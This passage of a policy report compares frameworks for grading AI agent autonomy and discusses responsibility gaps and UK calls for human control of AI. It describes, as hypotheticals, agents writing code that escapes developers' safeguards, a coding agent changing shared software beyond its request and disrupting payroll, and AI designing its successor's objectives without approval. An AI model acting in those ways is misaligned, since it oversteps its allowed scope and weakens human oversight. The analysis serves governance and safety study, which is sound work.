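In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agents from 0 to 5 on four properties instead of drawing a single line between systems that choose goals and systems that execute them. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and they adapt its scale from the levels for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change with whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly in the physical world. Goal complexity is how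 many subgoals an agent can handle and balance, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would base the strength of supervision on an agent's autonomy, and the safety requirements on its efficacy. Goal complexity indicates how hard it will be to check that an agent is doing what people want. An agent's scores on these scales can change even if the underlying model doesn't, for example when a developer gives a chatbot access to a web browser.

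Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not give goal selection its own scale. They include it in the top level of goal complexity, where an agent can do everything the lower levels require and can also "generate its own goal structures" and interpret underspecified objectives. In discussing generality, they add that more general agents can set themselves objectives in different domains.

But an agent can select goals without being able to handle complex ones. The warehouse robot that practises routes overnight chooses its own goals, though each is as simple as reaching a bay. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem managed an enormous number of subgoals to reach a goal that people had set. A Waymo car with a rider would get the same four scores as an empty one waiting for a request. Those scores would help a regulator estimate how much harm the car could do, but they wouldn't help the residents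 of Battleview Drive know whom to call.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a single scale of autonomy based on the user's role. It treats autonomy as something developers choose, since even a very capable agent can be built to consult its user before every step. It illustrates the levels with the example of a user who wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

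| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work on the plan and divide the tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans, and asks the user which topics to explore |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks the questions and data, and asks only for passwords or approval |
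| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

The user makes the same request at every level, so the scheme doesn't grade who supplied the goal. It does show who decides what the goal leaves open, and that the user loses the power to change the goal at level 5. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scheme with an older one by Morris and colleagues. In the older scheme, goals appear at the middle level, where a person and an AI "collaborator" coordinate goals as well as tasks.

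The weak point in Feng and colleagues' scheme is its definition of the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. An agent that follows another AI's every instruction is therefore at level 1, the lowest, even if no person has looked at its work for a week. To detect this, an assessor would have to trace the request back to the person who started it, if there was one.

Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent operates. Testers would run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then increase user involvement until its success rate reached a chosen threshold. An agent that reached the threshold without help would be at level 5. But the testers have to decide beforehand what counts as success, so the procedure measures how much help an agent needs to achieve a goal that is already set. It wouldn't show whether the agent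 asks or guesses when the goal is vague.

Other frameworks already use the five levels. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort a company's own agents by risk and requires stricter controls at higher levels.

### A line that no agent should cross

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, accept that autonomy comes in degrees but oppose developing agents with the highest degree, which can write and run new code. When developers write all the functions an agent can use, they can block dangerous ones, such as contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create functions its developers never considered, and so act in ways their safeguards don't cover. Even steps that are safe on their own can combine to cause harm.

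Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against these risks. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only because they compared different warning systems. A firm line also has an advantage over a sliding scale, since a company that gives up control in small steps may never take a step that looks alarming.

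This is a strong case for keeping people able to intervene, but it is not about who selects the goal. Mitchell and colleagues use "fully autonomous" to mean able to write and run code beyond preset limits, and their own sample program for such an agent starts from a user's request. In 1980, the computers' goal of detecting missiles came from people and never changed, and the failure was a factual error. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is fully autonomous in this sense. The travel company's coding agent writes and runs new code all day, and whether it qualifies depends on how tightly its developers restrict what that code can do.

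The opposing view is that risk depends on what an agent can do and what it has access to, regardless of who set its goal. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a single click of approval first. Safety rules might classify only the first agent as dangerous, but the risks are similar.

Misuse is the best test of this view, because the harmful goal comes from a person. In November 2026, attackers struck the computer systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. If he is right, people chose the target and AI helped them reach it, so a rule against AI choosing its own goals would not have prevented the attack. An agent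 that never drifted from its assigned goal would have been the most useful kind to the attackers.

A simple formula shows how the two concerns fit together:

expected harm per job = chance of a harmful goal × chance of success × damage.

Suppose a successful attack would cost €1 million and one attempt in ten succeeds. Suppose also that people give an agent a harmful goal in one job in 100,000, and that the agent forms one by itself in one job in a million. The expected harm per job is €1.00 from people's goals and €0.10 from the agent's own. Preventing the agent from ever forming a harmful goal would therefore save €0.10 per job, while restricting its access so that only one attempt in 100 succeeds would save €0.99.

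Nobody knows the real rates, and if they were reversed, the agent's own goals would be the larger problem. Restricting access would still save 99 cents, so it is the better rule to start with. The averages also leave out a difference in scale. A criminal can misuse only the agents they can access, whereas a harmful goal that arises in training may be in every copy of a model. Regulators therefore still need to find out where a harmful goal came from, because the remedy may be to arrest a person or to withdraw a model.

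### Who is responsible for a subgoal nobody chose?

When an agent causes harm that nobody intended, it may be that nobody has committed a crime. The philosopher Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their programmers can't check everything the machines have learned or control everything they do, so it seems unfair to hold the programmers responsible, and there is nobody else to blame.

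Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, replies that the gap appears only if we ignore what people built the machine for. An AI system may set goals for itself, but Popa regards these as subgoals that serve its designers' goals, unlike an animal's goal of survival, which no designer gave it. The system can have agency in a minimal sense, because it acts by itself according to a goal. But that goal belongs to people, so moral responsibility does too. Shea also thinks the purposes of current AI belong to people. To assign responsibility, Popa would ask which human goals the machine was meant to serve and which other norms it should have respected.

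Popa discusses a case from Matthias in which a toy robot learns to run around the apartment, collides with a child and injures them. Running around may have served the goal of entertaining the child, but nobody chose it as a subgoal. Popa answers that a toy shouldn't endanger a child to entertain them, and that designers should account for this when building and testing it. This is convincing because anyone who has watched a child play could have foreseen a collision.

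Popa's answer is weaker when nobody could have foreseen the harm. If a Mars rover learns a way of driving that lands it in a hole, Popa expects its designers to take responsibility and build a better rover next time. But a duty to improve the next machine is different from blame for the first accident, and Popa agrees with Matthias that people shouldn't be blamed for what they couldn't fully control. This leaves open who should pay for the damage. Many legal systems handle that separately by making manufacturers compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturers took reasonable care.

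Popa's premise that a system's own goals are always subgoals is also too strong. When the coin is somewhere else, running to the right-hand end isn't a means of collecting it. Popa's conclusion about responsibility still holds without this premise. People chose the agent's training levels, and if they had sold it as a product, they would also have decided that it was ready. They can be responsible for those decisions whatever goal the agent learned.

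Often several people have made such decisions. Suppose the travel company's coding agent updates the time-zone software, and this causes a payroll program that also uses it to pay the staff a day late. The developer asked only about night flights, the operator allowed the agent to change shared software, and another company trained the model. Popa allows for shared responsibility, but this doesn't settle how to divide it. Popa compares such cases to a road accident that an engineer attributes to the poor road and a police officer to the reckless driver, both correctly.

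The three questions from the beginning of this report help assign responsibility here. The developer supplied the goal, but the damage came from a choice that the goal left open. The agent can't bear responsibility for that choice, so most of the responsibility should go to whoever let the agent make it without review, in this case the operator. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly proposes that companies tie the autonomy they allow an agent to the accountability they are willing to assume. An operator who has chosen an agent's level of autonomy in advance can hardly claim afterwards that the agent acted on its own.

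### Which humans should be in control?

On 30 November 2026, Burnham discussed the attack on the ministry while calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and hopes to reach an agreement based on four "guardrails" listed by the Prime Minister's Office. AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors should not get hold of it.

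None of the four specifies who sets an AI system's goals. "We" could mean governments, developers or users, who often want different things. If AI did help the people who attacked the ministry, it did what its users wanted. Keeping AI away from bad actors would stop some people from giving it goals, but it wouldn't settle whose goals come first among everyone else. Burnham came closest when he said that elected governments should shape AI's future, but he was talking about policy in general, not any particular system.

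Burnham's advisers used a different standard, which was whether a model does what its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there is no known way to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Solving this problem would give developers reliable control over their models, but the public would get what it wanted only if the developers wanted the same thing or the law required them to provide it.

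Who sets the goals is most urgent for the danger Burnham emphasised, AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. An AI system that designs its successor may also write the objective function for training it, and would then be selecting the successor's goals. The power to step in would let people halt this process once they noticed a problem, but it wouldn't require anyone to approve the objective before training began. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and could include such a requirement.
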